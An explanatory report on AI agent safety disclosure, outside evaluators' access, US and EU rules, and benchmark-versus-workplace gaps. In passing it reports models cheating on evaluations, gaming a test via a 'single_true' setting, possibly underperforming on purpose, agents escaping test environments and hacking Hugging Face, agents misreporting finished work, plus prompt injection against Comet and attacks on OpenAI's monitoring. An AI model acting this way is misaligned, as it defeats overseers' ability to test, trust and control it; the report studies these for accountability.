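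Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%. The whole Index had 227 blank entries, so these eight fields account for more than half of the blanks, though they make up less than a fifth of all entries. The share of safety entries left blank was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

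A company with a blank entry may still have tested its agent, either privately or with results published in a language other than English or Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist. The Index also leaves out tests of the underlying model, so an agent that runs on Claude can have blank safety entries even though Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about Claude. That exclusion is reasonable, since the harness matters too, but it makes some products look less tested than they are.

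The AI Agent Index website gave the same counts in June 2026 and listed no corrections. It also reports that only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety tests of the agent itself. These figures describe products at the end of 2025, and some companies may have published more since then.

### Who tests the finished product?

The blanks also arise because several organisations often control different parts of one agent. Staufer and colleagues give ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and HubSpot's Breeze as examples.

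OpenAI controls the model, the harness and the hosted computer behind ChatGPT Agent, so it can test nearly the whole product. Its system card for the agent covers topics including jailbreaks, factual errors, cybersecurity and autonomy. Even OpenAI has little control over the outside websites and tools the agent uses.

Perplexity controls the browser in which Comet operates but relies on other companies' models. Those companies' safety tests cannot cover everything that may go wrong when Comet reads a hostile web page while the user is logged in to other services. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations, third-party tests or benchmark results for Comet itself. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results showing how well Comet resists it. Outside security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025.

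Control of Breeze is split three ways. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot runs the platform, and the business customer writes the instructions and chooses the approval settings. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into Breeze but did not publish the method or results. Its other safety information consists mostly of certificates for data security and privacy. These help customers judge whether HubSpot protects stored data, but not how often an agent makes mistakes such as sending a refund to the wrong person.

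Suppose a customer sets up Breeze to email clients whenever their records change. OpenAI has tested the model, but not with these instructions and records. HubSpot can test the platform but can't foresee every way customers will use it. The customer has the real records but can't inspect the model, and may never have tested an AI system before. Each of the three can reasonably assume that another has checked the part it can't see, so perhaps nobody tests the agent that emails the clients.

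In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a partial remedy, a standard inventory of what an agent may access, remember, change and delegate. They wrote inventories for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software identified all 33. A customer could use an inventory like this to see that an update had given an agent new powers, but not how well the agent uses them. The inventory also depends on companies to fill it in honestly.

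### Evaluations in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies that make models publish more about their tests than most agent builders do, but outsiders can rarely check the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 model developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about subjects including training data, evaluations and the effects of their products. It found that developers usually report many tests of capabilities and risks but say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some developers let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

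The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of this drop comes from changes to the index, which used new questions in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But scores also fell at most of the companies assessed in both years, including by 5 points at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and 29 at Meta. Some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs no longer revealed how much computing power it used for training, as it had in 2024.

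Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle for openness about their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. IBM scored highest, with 95, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop its watsonx agent while it runs. A high score for openness about models is evidently a poor guide to how much a company discloses about its agents.

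### What California and New York require

Two US states now legally require some disclosures that developers used to make voluntarily. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Roughly, the law's definition covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

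When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

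New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow SB 53 more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The federal government opposes both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself cannot repeal them.

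These laws will do little to fill the blanks in the AI Agent Index. They apply to companies that train very large models, so they don't require a business that builds an agent on someone else's model to publish anything. They concern catastrophic risks and don't require anyone to reveal how often an agent buys the wrong item or misreports its work. They also leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. Astra's card already contains far more than SB 53 requires, so the law probably matters most as a minimum that large developers must still meet when publishing becomes inconvenient.

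### Why developers withhold results

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private, and the strongest is to prevent misuse. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because many users may not have installed a fix yet. It also keeps private the detailed biological attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, though it showed them to selected outside reviewers. The public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and omits details an attacker could use.

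Secrecy also protects the tests from leaks like those that may have inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. At least two of OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level use unpublished material, and three of the four for the Critical level use experimental data that scientists had not released. Secret tests can still become too easy, and OpenAI is considering retiring both of those High-level tests because they may be saturated.

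The third reason is trade secrets. OpenAI measures how well Astra can speed up AI research partly by asking it to find 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. Astra scored 78%, below the threshold for High. Publishing those 41 problems would reveal how OpenAI conducts its research. In another test in the same group, the model must write efficient programs for hardware that OpenAI designed.

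Critics reply that companies withhold information selectively. Staufer and colleagues describe a weak form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes general principles about safety but little of the evidence needed to judge the risk. They point out that the developers of nine products had published capability benchmarks, often without comparable safety results. Companies have a commercial reason to publish benchmarks, which help to sell a product, and to withhold safety results that may discourage buyers.

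The criticism is persuasive because companies withhold much more than the reasons for secrecy justify. A company can reveal whether it tested its agent, in which setup and how many times, without helping an attacker or spoiling a test. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra broke into 10 of 22 software targets and Sol into one, but withheld the names of the software because almost all the flaws were still unknown to the public. Disclosing how much training data overlaps with public benchmarks would be similarly safe, yet Wan and colleagues found no company that did so adequately.

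Developers do publish some unflattering results. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and its launch announcement lists a score of 57.2% for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Readers have more difficulty telling what a company has left out. OpenAI recently retired a protein design test in which a model had to find the working design among five candidates without being told how many worked. Some early versions of its models had inferred that only one did, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI published the final scores and explained the fault, but readers could not have known if it had dropped the test without comment. A developer could prevent doubts about omitted tests by publishing a list of planned tests before running them and later accounting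 for each one.

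## What outside testers and regulators are allowed to see

A list of planned tests would show which results a developer had left out, but not whether the published results were right. To check those, outsiders need access to the model, and sometimes to the company's records and staff. The developer usually decides who gets access, how long it lasts and what the tester may publish.

### Levels of access

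*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides what testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. The levels in this table range from what every customer gets to what very few outsiders have had.

| Access | Question it can help answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How well does the agent work as sold? | Whether the model can't do a task or its safeguards prevent it |
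| An interface to the model before release | Does the model have known dangerous abilities? | Whether the finished product will behave the same way |
| A version without safeguards | What could someone do who got past the safeguards? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Raw reasoning | Did the model fail, cheat or hold back? | Whether the model writes down everything that affects its behaviour |
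| Internal data and staff | How strong are unreleased models, and are the company's safety claims true? | Anything the company chooses not to show |

The public product is the right thing to test for reliability and price. It is less suitable for measuring the most a model can do, because safeguards can hide abilities and usage limits can keep testers from doing enough runs for a firm result. Early access lets testers find dangers before the model is released to the public, but the developer may change the model again before then.

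Testers can use a version of a model without safeguards to answer questions they would otherwise have to guess at. For example, a tester could use a version trained only to be helpful to find out whether GPT-6 Astra could have answered the laboratory questions it declined in OpenAI's tests.

Customers usually see at most a summary of a model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the raw reasoning text helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating.

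Some testers also want to look inside the model. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, let them measure rare behaviour directly. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.95. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single pass. Fuller access lets testers retrain the model or alter its internal signals, which can expose abilities that ordinary questions miss.

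Outside testers need internal data and access to staff to answer questions about a company as a whole, such as whether it would notice misconduct by its own agents. METR reports that in 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Explaining an incident may take even more access. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR listed what independent investigators would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

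Each additional person with access could leak information such as log-probabilities, which can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. Attackers also target testers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Expanding External Access* argues that developers can manage these risks with methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. These methods seem realistic for a few trusted organisations but harder to apply to dozens of small ones.

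### Testers without special access

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that any customer can use. They run the same benchmarks on many companies' models, so their results are easier to compare than the developers' own. They can also repeat a test when a new version appears, and nobody has to approve what they publish. But when a model does badly on a cybersecurity task, they may not be able to tell whether it lacked the skill or refused the task. They also can't test the models that companies keep for internal use.

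Even a paying customer has to accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards. Testing the safeguards involves doing that, so the company can close the tester's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed the account of the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. Researchers also risk legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out.

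In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing problems. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Testers need both because a company that has promised not to sue them could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

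The main objection is that people with bad intentions would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for testers, or that a company could give suspended researchers a fair appeal. An independent body would also make it harder for a company to admit only researchers it expects to be friendly.

Many companies in the AI Agent Index have formal programmes for reporting security flaws. These programmes usually cover weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but they may not protect someone who shows that an agent often claims to have finished work it never did.

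### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received far more access and information than customers do. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

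METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

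The approval rule probably did little harm in this case. METR reported that Sol had cheated so often that it could not measure the model's time horizon reliably, which was an unflattering result for OpenAI. But readers can't know how OpenAI would have used its right of approval if METR had found something worse.

METR also describes a problem that better contract terms would not have solved. It found the fairly open nature of Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer or just better at hiding its misconduct. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot show which, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

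### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much of that internal access at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the improvement was due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide information.

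METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

The main evidence in the public version is a trend in benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with research.

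The investigation also let METR check a claim outsiders could not have tested. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR used Anthropic's private figures and got 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

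| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR studied | One model before release | Progress across a whole company |
| Deepest access | Raw reasoning and a "railfree" version | Internal records, scores of unreleased models, interviews |
| The developer's control | OpenAI had to approve the report | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| What METR could always publish | Findings based only on public information | Its overall conclusions on risk, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |

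### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its report, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed about the overall picture. Readers therefore have to trust how METR weighed the evidence as well as how it described it. Both readers and METR also have to trust that Anthropic supplied accurate data.

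A dispute over the benchmark trend shows how much this matters. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier models, which normally brings a one-time jump in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rose by 10 points in a normal year and by 19 in the latest one. If 5 of the 19 points came from the one-time jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's estimate from the real data is also about 1.4 times.

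Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the benchmark scores were only the part left unredacted. METR agrees that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. This may well be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it. Ord's figure falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so readers can be much more confident that progress has sped up than that it has doubled.

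Two later developments support METR's result. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced. Anthropic then stated in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed a threshold it had set for itself, based partly on what it expected from its next models. False statements in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so this is stronger evidence than a blog post. But the statement was not against the company's interests, since some investors would welcome faster progress.

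Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for research techniques, but readers cannot fully assess it because they cannot see what Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the complete report. Letting a second reader with no ties to either organisation see it would reduce the reliance on METR without giving competitors the details.

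Some redactions weaken a report less than this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic made only five redactions. METR (2026) judged that publishing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

METR's *Featured Research* notes that the companies METR studies provide its access and tokens, which could make it reluctant to displease them. Its record so far is reassuring. In May 2026, it found that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

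Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. This arrangement is separate from the acceleration study, and it is unclear whether its narrower rules on removals would have allowed METR to publish more of the study's evidence.

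UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator. METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier. Those in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

### Days instead of weeks

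Most testers get far less time than the eleven weeks METR had. In July 2026 some told Axios that the time they got before a release had shrunk from weeks to days. Larger tests were also becoming too expensive to run, and several testers often had to share one connection with a usage cap.

When testers share a cap on requests, an evaluation can take longer than a short testing period allows. Suppose an evaluation needs 1,000 runs, each with 500 requests to the model, and the connection accepts 100 requests a minute. The 500,000 requests would take about three and a half days. If four testers share the connection equally, each needs about two weeks. A tester with one week would have to drop half the runs and would have no time to repeat any that failed because of a broken tool.

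Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Expanding External Access*, periods of up to three weeks give testers time to use existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely to design new tests, build a suitable harness or rerun failures. More information doesn't help these testers much, because they have no time to study it. Better access to the model can partly compensate for the short testing period. With log-probabilities, for instance, testers need fewer runs to get a precise result.

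METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Funding solves part of the problem for outside testers, but it doesn't give them the right to see an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to keep good relations with the companies because the companies grant access voluntarily. He attributes the short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. He is plainly right about the first two, which a developer could fix at once, but hard benchmarks would be expensive even if access were guaranteed.

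### The British and American institutes

Government testers also depend on developers' cooperation. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. It publishes results in its own research papers, and developers include them in system cards, such as those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These publications contain some of the best public evidence about agents, including AISI's findings on token budgets, but they do not regularly cover every major product.

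AISI also works with other governments on how to test agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a project with participants from seven other countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Commission. In one part, led by Singapore, testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether an agent would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The safer model behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. The best rates in an earlier exercise based on conversation were around 99%, though the models and topics were different.

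The published account calls the models only "Model A" and "Model B", because the main purpose was to improve testing methods. Other testers can learn from it, for example, that the AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually too lenient. A company choosing an agent can learn that leaks are a common problem, but it can't tell which product to avoid.

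The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, mainly of risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

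CAISI therefore sees far more than the public does, and most of what it learns stays within government. One of its public reports, from 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI could run that test without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download the models.

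The centre's independence is also in doubt. It had no permanent legal basis when it signed the May agreements. Its previous director, Collin Burns, had lasted four days before being forced out, reportedly because White House officials disliked Burns's ties to Anthropic. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. (The article calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.)

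The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment that includes independent audits. Duball describes this as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration's AI task force has since set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The public will learn little from an audit unless the auditor can publish the standard it applies and the reasons for its verdict.

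### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator powers that METR, AISI and CAISI lack. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act itself does not require an outsider to carry out the evaluation.

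The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

Under the Code, evaluators must have "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access* proposes a definition for each. Best practice would let evaluators question the model and give them minimal information. The state of the art would add limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the most innovative level would give full access to both internals and information. The Commission has not made the researchers' proposal binding. The Code is more specific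 about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Code also offers researchers some of the protection that Longpre and colleagues called for. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to released models. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure rules. These commitments don't protect researchers whom the company hasn't accepted as evaluators, or those who study products from companies that haven't signed.

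Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can be fined for refusing the Commission access, but they lose only some goodwill if they refuse METR.

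The Commission may soon make its first major use of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission will have the least power over unreleased models, which the public knows least about. Even a successful investigation may reveal little to buyers, since the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

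### Does testing at release come too late?

Companies now use their strongest models internally before outsiders know that they exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. The oldest had therefore existed for more than three months. On tasks that a program can grade, agents' time horizons grow by nearly 80% in three months at the pace METR measures. Staff who used the strongest of the three models estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews and are probably unreliable, but they show how heavily Anthropic already relied on the model.

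For some dangers, a test just before release is too late. A model can attack other computers during its safety tests, as in the Hugging Face case, and thieves can steal it while only employees have access. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, now says release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing.

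Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. This would give a warning while there was still time to act, but an unfinished model keeps changing, so testers would have to repeat their work and would need more time and computing power, which they already lack. Developers can also restrict internal use until a model passes certain tests, as OpenAI did with Astra, although OpenAI set and ran those tests itself.

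METR prefers to assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model. METR (2025) proposed combining these assessments into public reports on the whole industry, and its work at Anthropic shows that a reviewer can study unreleased models this way. Regular reviews would also be harder for a company to rush, because they would not hold up a product launch. They still depend on companies' consent, and so far they concern the loss of control over AI and similar severe risks.

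For a customer who wants to know whether an agent books the right room, the earliest sensible time to test is at release, because the agent's harness, permissions and prices may not be final before then. The organisations with the deepest access rarely ask such questions, so much of the evidence has to come from people who use the finished product at work.

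## Why benchmark scores differ from results at work

AI agents often perform worse at work than on benchmarks, and occasionally better. In a typical benchmark task, the goal is clear, a program scores the result, and the agent starts with all the information it needs. The agent works alone, and its mistakes do no harm. Few jobs meet all these conditions, and each difference affects the results differently.

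### How a test differs from a job

Clear goals make benchmark tasks easier than real work. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, reports that expert graders rated 89% of a 220-task public subset of GDPval as well specified. A manager who asks an agent to "sort out the venue for March" has specified much less. The agent has to guess whether the manager wants a booking or a shortlist, and it may complete the wrong task, even if it does it well.

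Automatic scoring limits which tasks a benchmark can include. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long tasks that professionals had already done in their own work. Reproducing an existing game would qualify, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but designing a new role-playing game would not, because a program can't tell whether it is good. Agents do worse on work that requires judgement, as METR's November results showed, so leaving it out raises scores. The scoring program also checks only what its author thought of, so it may accept code that nobody would want to maintain or reject a good answer in an unexpected form.

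Many benchmarks also give the agent the right documents. In AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the agent has to find them. The benchmark's 91 tasks belong to projects lasting several weeks, and the relevant facts are spread across thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model in the June 2026 results, met every requirement in only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that appear only when a reader combines several sources. A busy customer could easily miss those details too.

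Colleagues can make work harder or easier for an agent. In a 2024 experiment, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere simulated a software company in which AI models played the other employees. PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?* reports that the best agent completed 24% of the 175 tasks. The agents had trouble with things people find easy, such as closing a pop-up window or waiting ten minutes before escalating a problem. Today's models are much stronger. Colleagues can also help an agent by pointing out a mistake and asking for a second draft, whereas most benchmarks grade only the first.

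Tests count every failure equally, however serious the mistake would be in practice. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, one of which involved checking freight payments. In 214 of 531 attempts (40%), the agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Each counted as one failure, as did a correct answer that left out the name of a required source file. At work, a few serious mistakes can outweigh many successes. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices, saves £20 of staff time on each of the 98 it gets right, and loses £1,500 on each of the other two. The company is £1,040 worse off, even though the agent succeeded 98% of the time.

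### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that OpenAI has stopped using, offers a good way to see what automatic scoring misses. Its problems come from open-source projects, so researchers can ask the maintainers, who decide what goes into each project, whether they would accept an agent's repair. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these repairs. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each repair.

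Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also showed them 47 repairs that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

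Some of the rejected repairs worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or failed to fix the reported bug. The failures became less serious as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures involved only code quality.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a repair after the first review. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

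METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the benchmark's tests, although OpenAI's audit found that some of those tests reject correct repairs. METR checked 31 failed repairs to 27 problems and found a valid repair for only one of the problems, so the assumption probably makes little difference, but the sample is small.

Newer benchmarks are meant to score directly whether a code change is acceptable. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, introduced one called FrontierCode in June 2026. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what would make a change acceptable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission gets zero if it fails any requirement that counts as a blocker. Otherwise, it earns a weighted score for the requirements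 it meets. The final figure is an average over five attempts.

Readers can easily mistake that average for the share of changes a maintainer would accept. If an agent's five attempts at a task score 90%, 80%, 70%, 0% and 0%, the average is 48%, but a maintainer might accept only the first attempt, or 20% of them. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which is closer to what maintainers need to know.

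Benchmark scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1's main set of 100 tasks, about the same as Claude Fable 5's 53.5%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with instructions, similar to some it receives in Codex, to avoid unrelated changes, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI did not optimise these instructions for the benchmark, and they would be sensible in daily use. A customer who runs the model without them may get code that maintainers like less.

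FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. If the new version keeps the weighted scoring, the share of changes that a maintainer would merge could be well below half. The two versions are different tests, so the drop from about 53% on version 1.1 does not mean that models have got worse.

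### Did AI make programmers faster?

Using AI may not save time, even when it produces code that a maintainer would accept. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced open-source developers. It decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 of their own tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown surprised many experts, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR suggests that its study of maintainers makes it slightly less surprising. If about half of the "solved" problems still needed work, developers may have spent much of their time on that work.

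The 2025 result no longer describes current tools. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR suspected the true benefit was larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Such trials become harder to run as agents become more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

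### ShellBench and everyday tasks

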